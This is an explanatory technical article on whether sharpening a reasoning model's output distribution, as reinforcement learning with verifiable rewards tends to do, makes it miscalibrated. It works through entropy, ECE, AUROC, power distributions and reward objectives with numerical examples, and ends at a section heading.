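# Does distribution sharpening make reasoning models miscalibrated?

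## What concentration and calibration each measure

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs, and the share of runs that end in a given answer is a natural measure of the model's confidence in it. For example, two models might each answer an arithmetic problem 100 times, and both might give 42 in 95 of the samples and 36 in the other five. Both might also split 95 to 5 on many other problems, yet the first model's more common answer might be right on 95% of the problems and the second model's on 60%.

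These two models are equally concentrated and have identical entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. They can be told apart only by checking whether their answers are correct. A model that gives the same answer in 95% of its samples is calibrated if such answers are correct 95% of the time, and overconfident by 35 points if they are correct 60% of the time. The most common way of training reasoning models tends to concentrate their answers, and researchers often call the result overconfidence without checking accuracy.

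### How a reasoning model answers, and what its training rewards

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model first generates hundreds or thousands of tokens of working, called the reasoning chain, and then the few tokens of the answer. Most of the randomness in this process enters during the reasoning chain.

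The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network that scores responses. RLVR replaces it with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward only if it is correct. In a well-known example, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, drew 16 responses to each question. They checked the final answers by rule, added a reward for correct formatting, and put no constraint on the reasoning itself. Their algorithm, GRPO, raises the probability of responses that scored better than others to the same question. During training, the model's average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

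Confidence has no place in that reward. A right answer that the model gives in 51% of its samples earns exactly as much, each time it appears, as one that it gives in 99%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that maximising average reward can in practice leave a model with much of its probability on single outputs. Any shift of probability towards outputs that the model already favoured is called sharpening. (The textbook version raises every probability to a power and rescales, which gives the power distribution.)

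### What entropy measures

For a set of possible answers *a* with probabilities *p(a)*, entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log p(a).$$

The entropy H is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and the 95-to-5 split of the opening example gives 0.20. Because the formula uses only the probabilities, H is 0.20 whether the answer with 95% is right or wrong.

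Papers on RLVR use "entropy" for several quantities. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes the entropy of the complete response from the average token entropy. The latter, which training software usually logs, is the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, averaged over positions and responses. Both differ from the entropy of the final answers. For example, a model that always answers 42 but words its working in many different ways has high response entropy and zero answer entropy.

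Yu and colleagues also show why a fall in entropy is hard to interpret. Let *p* be the chance that a sampled response is right. Then the entropy of the response splits exactly into three parts:

$$H(\text{response}) = h(p) + p\,H(\text{response}\mid\text{right}) + (1-p)\,H(\text{response}\mid\text{wrong}),$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. Computing the left side takes only the model. Computing the parts on the right takes an answer key as well. The total can fall because wrong responses have become rarer, or because the model has dropped some of its correct ways of solving the problem. It can also fall because the model has settled into reliable failure: *h(p)* has the same value at 95% right as at 5% right.

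Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 with six variants of RLVR. One variant drove entropy close to zero early in training, and its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the problems in a standard mathematics set. The variants' accuracy ranking did not match their entropy ranking, and the best variant depended on model size and metric. Each run used a single random seed, so the exact rankings deserve little weight. But Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, where they correlated entropy with average accuracy over the course of training. The correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark and 0.05 on one year's mathematics competition.

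If low entropy can occur with either high or low accuracy, it cannot by itself show that a model is overconfident. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) treats lower token entropy as higher confidence, which is a reasonable definition. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) says entropy collapse makes a model "overly confident", but "overly" implies a claim about accuracy that entropy does not support. Jin and colleagues link entropy collapse to miscalibration. Their evidence is that, after GRPO training, the average log probability per token rose for both right and wrong responses, and the gap between them shrank. The smaller gap makes right and wrong responses harder to tell apart, but it does not establish miscalibration, which depends on how often responses at a given probability are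 right.

### Three readings of confidence

Researchers read a model's confidence in three main ways.

The opening example uses answer frequency, which is the share of sampled responses that end in a given answer, whatever their wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw 50 responses per question and group those that mean the same. They take the largest group's share as the model's confidence and mark that group's answer, the plurality answer, right or wrong.

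Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, given all the text before them. It can be computed from a single response. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes about its own answer, such as "90% sure".

After a long chain of reasoning, answer frequency and token probability measure different things. Write *x* for the question, *c* for a reasoning chain and *a* for an answer. Then

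$$P(a\mid x) = \sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,c).$$

Answer frequency estimates the left side, which averages over all the chains the model might write. Token probability is $P(a\mid x,c)$ for the one chain it did write. Suppose 60 chains in 100 reach 42 and 40 reach 36. Once a chain has ended with "so the total is 36", the token 36 is nearly certain to come next. The answer frequency of 42 is therefore 0.60, while the token probability of the final answer is near 0.99 in all 100 samples, including the 40 where that answer is 36.

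Real models behave much like this. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) drew 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models before any further training. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and the task, the model assigned the final answer token a probability above 0.99, whether the answer was right or wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also attributes weak token-level signals in reasoning models to uncertainty being spread along the whole reasoning chain, so that the answer token reflects only a small part of it.

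Token probability also depends on the prompt, even without reasoning. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers of five open models and changed only the text in front of them. The mean token score of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. Relative to accuracy, the models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

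Stated confidence is also generated text, and it too changes with how the model is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for a verbal label, and for a choice between answering and passing. The three measures hardly correlated, and the highest correlation between any two was 0.25. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0, so answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had claimed 90% confidence or more. These were small models without reasoning training, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, a finding that a model is overconfident is incomplete without the measure of confidence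 used, and often the prompt.

### Calibration, worked through on ten answers

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. The standard definition for neural networks comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{answer is right}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p,$$

so that of 100 answers held at 0.8, about 80 are right. The probability runs over a set of questions together with their true answers. On a single question the plurality answer is simply right or wrong, and a confidence of 0.8 is neither borne out nor refuted.

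Two summary numbers are common. The confidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, first sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and then averages the distance between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

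A third number, AUROC, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here are ten invented answers, six of them right, with three different confidence scores.

| Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
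| 3 | yes | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 4 | no | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 5 | yes | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 7 | no | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 8 | no | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 9 | yes | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 10 | no | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Average confidence | | 0.66 | 0.982 | 0.60 |
| Confidence gap | | +0.06 | +0.382 | 0 |
| ECE | | 0.14 | 0.382 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 |

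For Score A, three of the four answers at 0.90 are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.15. At 0.60, two of four are right, an excess of 0.10. At 0.30, one of two is right, a shortfall of 0.20. ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. The confidence gap is only 0.06, because the underconfidence at 0.30 cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.60 and 0.90. ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction.

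Score B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, and keeping only the answers scored above 0.98 would leave no wrong ones. But it is very badly calibrated, because it assigns 97% confidence to answers that are all wrong. Score C gives every answer the overall success rate, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among answers.

AUROC depends only on the order of confidence scores, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged but can make ECE much better or worse. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 70.5 (out of 100) on mathematics for agreement between two samples, and 71.3 for stated confidence from a single sample. These figures measure how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones, but they don't show whether its confidence scores are too high.

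Calibration can change even when the model's confidence does not. When Yaldiz and colleagues trained the smallest of their models with GRPO, its token probabilities stayed concentrated near 1, but its ECE on a set of common-sense questions fell from 29.9 to 24.4 percentage points. Most of that improvement came from a rise in accuracy from 67.5% to 73.7%.

Changing the questions can have just as large an effect. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, when confidence was measured by answer frequency, instruction-tuned models reasoning step by step were underconfident on grade-school word problems and overconfident on a set made up mainly of competition-level problems. Pooling questions can also hide calibration errors. If a model has 95% confidence in every answer, and is right on all the easy questions and 90% of an equal number of hard ones, it is perfectly calibrated on the mixture but miscalibrated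 on each half. A calibration result is therefore always specific to a set of questions, whereas the entropy of a model's answers to a question doesn't depend on which answers are marked correct.

### As sharp as possible, subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, 2007) define sharpness as the concentration of the forecast distributions, which depends on the forecasts alone, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. They recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

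Gneiting and colleagues use a simulation to show why forecasts need both calibration and sharpness. Each day has a randomly drawn state, and the outcome scatters around that state with variance 1. One forecaster observes the state and issues a bell curve centred on it, with variance 1. Another ignores the state and issues the same curve every day, centred on the long-run average with variance 2. Over 10,000 simulated days both pass a standard test of calibration, but the first is plainly the better forecaster because its forecasts are sharper. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture, in deliberately loose terms, that the sharpest forecasts compatible with calibration are the ideal ones.

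The same logic applies to right and wrong answers under the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. At confidence *p*, a calibrated model has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as *p* moves towards 0 or 1, so concentration improves the score when accuracy rises to match confidence. The first model in the opening example scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The second scores 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625, and would score 0.24 if it gave the same answers with 60% confidence.

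A confidence measure can have lower calibration error but also lower resolution, which is how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall average. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampling agreement on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence achieved its low ECE largely by staying close to the overall success rate, much like Score C. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.50 after recalibration.

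## How far probability can concentrate before confidence exceeds accuracy

If a model should be as concentrated as calibration permits, it helps to know that limit. Researchers can find it without any training by concentrating the model's answer probabilities with a fixed rule and comparing the new confidence with how often the answers are right.

### Sharpening and the power distribution

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening more generally, as any process that tilts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, which is a score that comes from the model alone, without an answer key or human feedback. Their main example is the log probability of the complete response. For that case, they call a model sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to the original model's most likely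 response.

This definition does not include correctness. Huang and colleagues treat it as a separate, empirical question whether the responses with the highest self-reward are also the best, and they have some evidence that this is so. When they sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small open model, correct solutions had noticeably higher probability than incorrect ones. But this tendency has exceptions, and calibration depends on how common they are.

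A single number, the exponent α of the power distribution, sets the amount of sharpening. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, apply that distribution to complete responses *y*:

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

At α = 1 nothing changes. At α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As α grows without bound, all the probability moves to the single most likely response.

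The same distribution is the end point of one kind of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model is rewarded for the log probability of its response under the original model, and penalized by β times the KL divergence, which measures how far it has moved from the original. Huang and colleagues show that the best model under this objective is the original raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that this is Karan and Du's distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 corresponds to α = 4. RLVR differs because its reward depends on whether the answer is right.

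### Two answers, at 0.70 and 0.30

The effect on calibration is easiest to see if the power acts on the final answers, with all the responses that reach the same answer pooled first. Suppose every question in a set has two possible answers, and a model gives the top one 0.70 and the other 0.30. The model is calibrated, so its top answer is right on 70% of the questions. With α = 4, the top answer's probability becomes

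$$\frac{0.7^4}{0.7^4+0.3^4}=\frac{0.2401}{0.2482}=0.967.$$

The top answer to each question is unchanged, so it is still right 70% of the time. Confidence now exceeds accuracy by 27 percentage points.

But the model has also become more accurate. Before sharpening, a single sampled answer was right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. After sharpening, the probability was 0.967 × 0.7 + 0.033 × 0.3 = 0.69. A benchmark that grades one response per question would show an 11-point improvement but would not measure the overconfidence.

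| α | Confidence in top answer | Accuracy of top answer | Confidence gap | Single-sample accuracy | Brier score of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.580 | 0.210 |
| 1.5 | 0.781 | 0.70 | +0.081 | 0.612 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.70 | +0.145 | 0.638 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.70 | +0.267 | 0.687 | 0.281 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.70 | +0.300 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

In this example, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by 2.5 points for each point of single-sample accuracy gained, whatever the α. The Brier score rises by the square of the gap. A gap also appears when the model gives one sampled answer, rather than its top answer, and uses that answer's probability as its confidence. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.58 before sharpening, but at α = 4 confidence is 0.94 and accuracy is 0.69.

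*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) applies the power to the answer distribution, as the example does, and shows that a whole-number power can be expressed exactly in terms of that many independent reasoning chains. For α = 4, this means drawing four answers and keeping them only if all four agree. All four are the top answer 24.0% of the time and the other answer 0.8% of the time, so the top answer makes up 96.7% of the unanimous groups. But the four answers come from one model, so on a question where its top answer is wrong, more draws will mostly repeat the error. A confidence of 0.967 would be correct if the answers came instead from four independent witnesses who all agreed and were each right 70% of the time.

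If the probabilities stay at 0.70 and 0.30 but the top answer is right on 97% of the questions, the model starts out underconfident by 0.27. The same sharpening with α = 4 again raises its confidence to 0.967, but this now corrects its calibration, because 0.967 is within half a percentage point of the top answer's accuracy. Single-sample accuracy also rises from 0.69 to 0.94. This case is realistic, since base models that reason before answering are often underconfident.

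With two answers, the power multiplies the log odds of the top answer by α. So if the top answer has probability *p* (above one half) and is right with frequency *A*, confidence equals accuracy at

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\log\frac{A}{1-A}}{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

For *p* = 0.70, this limit, α*, is 1 when the top answer is right 70% of the time, 2.6 at 90%, 4.1 at 97% and 5.4 at 99%. Any sharpening beyond α* makes the model overconfident. α* is finite unless the top answer is always right.

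### Full concentration

A fully concentrated model gives every answer a confidence of 1. All its answers then fall into the same bin, and the expected calibration error is the distance between 1 and the share that are right:

$$\text{ECE}=1-\text{accuracy}.$$

A model that has 100% confidence in every answer is calibrated only if it is always right. Its confidence also can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 if it gets some right and some wrong.

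A weaker form of the result holds before the limit. If a model is sharpened in Huang and colleagues' sense and has a single most likely response to each prompt, its average confidence in its plurality answers is at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ). When ε and δ are both 0.05, this bound is about 0.90, so a model whose plurality answers are right less than 90% of the time must be overconfident on average. The bound holds however the model became concentrated, whether through a sampling method or a long training run.

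The calibration error of a fully concentrated model depends on its accuracy. Its ECE is 0.01 on questions it answers with 99% accuracy and 0.60 on harder questions it answers with 40% accuracy.

### Undoing the change

Anyone who knows the exact sharpened probabilities and the exponent can recover the original probabilities. Raising 0.967 and 0.033 to the power 1/4 and renormalising gives 0.70 and 0.30 again. If the exponent is unknown, it can be estimated from a set of questions with known answers by temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended for neural classifiers. This method raises all the probabilities to the power 1/*T*, with the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on those questions. Log loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the true answer. In the example, the best *T* is 4. With two answers per question, temperature scaling keeps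 the questions in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change.

A reasoning model's exact answer probabilities are rarely available, though, because each is a sum over every chain the model might write. In practice, people estimate them by sampling a few dozen responses and counting how often each answer appears.

Suppose the model was calibrated before sharpening and gave its top answer a probability of 0.70 on half of the questions and 0.90 on the other half. At α = 4, counting sampled answers still partly separates the two groups. In 64 draws, a question from the first group gives about two answers on average that differ from the top answer, while all 64 draws agree 99% of the time for a question from the second. At α = 10, the probabilities become 0.9998 and 0.9999999997, and all 64 draws agree 98.7% of the time in the first group and practically always in the second. When all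 64 agree, the observed frequency is 1, and raising it to a power can't recover the original 0.70 or 0.90. Seeing a single different answer would take about 4,800 draws on average in the first group and 3.5 billion in the second.

Unanimous answers are right about 80% of the time across the two groups, so labelling them all 0.80 can still restore calibration on average. But the common label doesn't show which answers had probabilities of 0.70 and which had 0.90. It gives a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.15 for the original probabilities. The difference is small here only because 0.70 and 0.90 are fairly close.

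### When sharpening changes the top answer

So far we have applied the power to answers, so the top answer has stayed the same. Karan and Du apply it to complete responses, which can change the plurality answer. Suppose the right answer is 42 and two responses reach it, each with probability 0.20. One response reaches 36, with probability 0.30. Thirty other responses, with probability 0.01 each, all reach different answers.

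| α | Probability of 42 (right) | Probability of 36 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

At α = 2, a single sample is right more often than before because the thirty stray responses have almost disappeared. But a vote over many samples, which used to return 42, now returns 36. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) proposes a modified form of sharpening that preserves the support voting depends on. At α = 4, a single sample is worse too, and the model is 0.72 confident in a wrong answer.

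Sharpening helps when a model gives a correct response more probability than any single incorrect one but still usually answers incorrectly, because the incorrect responses together hold more probability. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes such models.

Two mathematical results explain when a larger α raises accuracy. Tomihari and Sato proved that the rate of change equals the covariance, under the sharpened distribution, between a response's reward and its log probability. In October 2026, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, put this into a simpler form for answers that are either right or wrong. If *P* is the chance that a sampled response to one question is right, then

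$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=P(1-P)\,\delta,$$

where δ is the average log probability of right responses minus that of wrong responses. Accuracy rises while right responses are, on average, the more probable ones, and falls when they are the less probable ones. The factor *P*(1 − *P*) makes the change slow when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

The sign of δ can change as α grows, because its averages are taken under the sharpened distribution. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare the sign at α = 1 with the sign in the limit of large α, where only the most probable right response and the most probable wrong response matter. If both signs are positive, sharpening helps at first and again at very large α, and if both are negative, it harms at both ends. If δ starts positive and ends negative, sharpening helps and then harms, as with 42 and 36. If δ starts negative and ends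 positive, sharpening harms and then helps. In the limit, a model gets a question right exactly when its most probable response is right, and its calibration error is the share of questions on which that response is wrong.

Sharpening has often raised accuracy substantially in experiments. Karan and Du used α = 4 on the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a sampler that repeatedly rewrites part of a response and accepts or rejects the change according to its probability. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for GRPO training. As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied the same sampler to a network with random weights. Sharpening also raised the probability of that network's responses, but their accuracy stayed at zero.

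The best α differs from question to question. Xiao and colleagues tried five values on 20 MATH500 problems. One problem reached its best accuracy only at α = 16, while another was already at 100% at α = 2. Compared with using the best value for each problem, using α = 2 for all of them lowered average accuracy by 0.13, and using α = 4 lowered it by 0.17. The sample is small, and picking the best of five noisy estimates makes the loss look somewhat larger than it is.

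They set α separately for each question. Since the right answer is unknown, they use agreement among the samples as a stand-in, and increase α when the most frequent answers also come from the more probable responses. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised MATH500 accuracy to 81.4%. Some of the gain may come from voting, because their method returns the most frequent of its sampled answers while Karan and Du's returns a single response. The rule also risks worsening calibration, because when the samples agree on a wrong answer and the responses that reach it are also the more probable ones, it concentrates still more probability on that answer.

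These experiments may not have measured the power distribution. In a second analysis from October 2026, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that existing samplers do not reach it with a realistic amount of computation. Instead, the samplers keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest, and the value of α makes little difference. That could explain why Karan and Du saw roughly stable accuracy for every α above 2. It also means that the curves for the 20 problems, which Xiao and colleagues produced with Karan and Du's sampler, reflect that sampler as much as sharpening, though the formula for *dP/dα* is unaffected.

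Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly, with α = 4. The results varied:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH500, and from 35.9% to 41.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions.
- Phi-3.5-mini-instruct improved from 38.9% to 43.6% on MATH500, less than with one of the inexact samplers (46.6%).
- The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short responses. Every extra token lowers the probability of a complete response, so the most probable response can be one that barely attempts the problem.

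Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. For the Qwen instruct model, it fell as α increased, as one would expect when the samples become more alike. But at α = 1.5 and large *k*, it was higher than without sharpening, so mild sharpening had brought out correct solutions that were previously too rare to appear.

*Sharpen Without Search* trains a model on responses weighted by a power distribution and then measures the exponent α that the model has learned. It ranged from 1.19 to 2.02, depending on one training setting. As a rough illustration, those exponents would raise a calibrated 0.70 in the two-answer example to 0.73 and 0.85. Confidence would then exceed accuracy by 0.03 and 0.15, compared with 0.27 at α = 4.

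### When the right answer is a distribution

All of this assumes that each question has one right answer. A probability of 0.70 then reflects the model's limitations, and a better model could justifiably give a probability closer to 0 or 1. But suppose a model is continuing a story in which someone draws a marble, without looking, from a bag of seven red marbles and three blue ones. The correct probability of red is 0.70 because of what is in the bag, and no improvement in the model would change it. Sharpening with α = 4 raises 0.70 to 0.967, which is 0.27 too high. For questions like this, entropy has a correct value, so a model with lower entropy must be wrong.

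*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind. In one of its prompts, a character draws from 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure was a little over 50%. Sharpening the correct probabilities that much would take an α of about 570, so GPT-4o seems more likely to have followed a rule of choosing the larger number. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever colour came first in the prompt.

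Lovering and colleagues tested 12 models on three sets of such problems: coloured marbles, short stories with two possible outcomes, and uniform draws from a range of whole numbers. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. In the eight open models, which could be compared with their base versions, instruction tuning had reduced entropy by 0.50, 0.36 and 1.19 bits on the three sets (a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit). On the two sets with two options, a fixed rule that gave 70% to the larger number came closer to the correct probabilities than any model did. These models are now old and none was a reasoning model, so the figures document the problem in earlier models but are weak evidence about current ones.

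Sharpening may not be the only cause of such errors, since a model could get the probabilities wrong before it is sharpened. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue that more ambiguous next-token distributions are harder to learn accurately, taking more capacity to store and more training steps to fit. They confirmed this on synthetic tasks where the true distribution is known, and found signs of the same effect in language models trained on real text.

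Human text is the most important case of a target that is itself a distribution, since people continue the same opening in many different ways. No answer key exists, but there is a test that a perfect model would pass. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text:

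$$H(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^{*}}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y)\bigr],$$

where $\hat p$ is the model and $p^{*}$ the distribution of human text. The left side is how surprising the model's own text is to it on average, and the right side is how surprising human text is. If entropy is too high, generated text tends towards incoherence; if it is too low, towards repetition. Passing the test does not prove that a model matches human text, because two different distributions can satisfy the equation.

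Cao and colleagues measured entropy in 19 base models, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming problems. Entropy was too high, starting near the log loss and rising as the generated text grew longer. They attribute this rise to small errors that accumulate as the model continues from its own output. Larger models were hardly better on articles and stories and moderately better on code.

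Some sharpening is therefore the right remedy for a base model that writes prose, and the power distribution indicates how much. Write *p* for the base model and $p_\alpha$ for its sharpened version. The log loss of $p_\alpha$ on human text is lowest where its derivative with respect to α is zero, which happens when

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^{*}}[\log p(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\alpha}[\log p(y)].$$

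If we multiply both sides by −α and add the logarithm of the normalising constant, the left side becomes the log loss of $p_\alpha$ and the right side becomes its entropy. The α with the lowest log loss therefore makes the model entropy calibrated, and a larger α makes its entropy lower than its log loss. The same reasoning applies to stopping at α* with two answers. Nobody can compute this correction exactly, because the normalising constant is a sum over every possible text.

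The practical substitutes also reduce entropy, but they raise log loss, meaning the model covers less of what people write. Cao and colleagues found this both for lower sampling temperatures, which sharpen each next-token distribution separately, and for instruction tuning. The largest instruction-tuned models were overcorrected, with entropy below log loss. Larger Qwen2.5 models lost more entropy and gained more log loss than smaller ones, but this pattern did not hold reliably in other model families. They also prove that a feasible algorithm could in principle calibrate entropy without raising log loss, by adjusting each candidate token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. The algorithm would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, and they describe it as impractical.

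## What the training reward does to an uncertain model

RLVR rewards only correct answers, whereas raising probabilities to a power favors likely answers whether or not they are correct. Whether RLVR makes a model overconfident depends largely on whether the model can learn which answer is correct.

### Log loss and reward on the same hundred questions

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 questions, so it gives the same answer probabilities for all of them. Answer A is right on 60 of the questions, and answer B is right on the other 40. The model gives A probability *q* and B probability 1 − *q*.

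A base model learns by minimising log loss. Averaged over these questions, that loss is

$$L(q) = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q).$$

The slope of the expected log loss, −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*), is zero at *q* = 0.6, so the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%, which is how often A is right. This is an example of the link between log loss and calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues prove.

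Now suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is

$$J(q) = 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

The average reward rises in a straight line with *q*, so it is highest at *q* = 1. Moving from 0.6 to 1 raises it from 0.52 to 0.60. But A is still right on only 60 of the 100 questions, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.4. The log loss at *q* = 1 is infinite, because the model gives no probability to an answer that is right 40 times in 100. If A were right on only 51 questions, the reward would still be highest at *q* = 1, and the gap would grow to 0.49. *SanSi* and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describe the same incentive, the latter as a reason for models to guess when they are uncertain.

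This reward causes the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. *SanSi* (2026) trains a model to choose among given options and reduces the reward by the probability the model gave its chosen answer. In the example, A then earns 0.6 − *q* on average, and B earns 0.4 − (1 − *q*), or *q* − 0.6. A earns more when *q* is below 0.6 and B earns more when it is above, so training settles at 0.6. The resulting update follows the slope of the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest probability has the best expected score. In three runs, this form of reinforcement learning had a lower ECE than ordinary supervised training at similar accuracy (0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079).

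The choice of algorithm also matters. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods each maximise an increasing function *h* of the pass rate *t*, the chance that a sampled response to a question is right. In the example, *t* is *q* on the A questions and 1 − *q* on the B questions, so each method maximises 0.6*h*(*q*) + 0.4*h*(1 − *q*).

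| Method | *h*(*t*) | Best *q* | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the basic method | *t* | 1 | 0.40 |
| GRPO (idealised) | arcsin √*t* | 1 | 0.40 |
| MaxRL, 2 terms | first 2 terms of the series for log *t* | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| MaxRL, 4 terms | first 4 terms | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| MaxRL, all terms | log *t* | 0.60 | 0 |

GRPO, like REINFORCE, pushes *q* to 1. Because arcsin √*q* and arcsin √(1 − *q*) always add up to π/2, the average is a constant plus 0.2 arcsin √*q*, which increases until *q* = 1.

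MaxRL comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It averages the update over the right samples only, where REINFORCE averages over all samples, so a rare success gets more weight. The objective then matches the opening terms of the series

$$\log t = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-t)^k}{k},$$

and drawing more samples per question adds more terms. The first term alone is REINFORCE. Fine-tuning on right samples and discarding the wrong ones, known as rejection sampling, has nearly the same objective.

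The choice of *h* determines whether a model ends up calibrated on questions it can't tell apart. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any *h* over plain *t*, since a sufficiently flexible model that fully maximises any of them puts all its probability on right answers. Their reasoning holds if the model can get every question right.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

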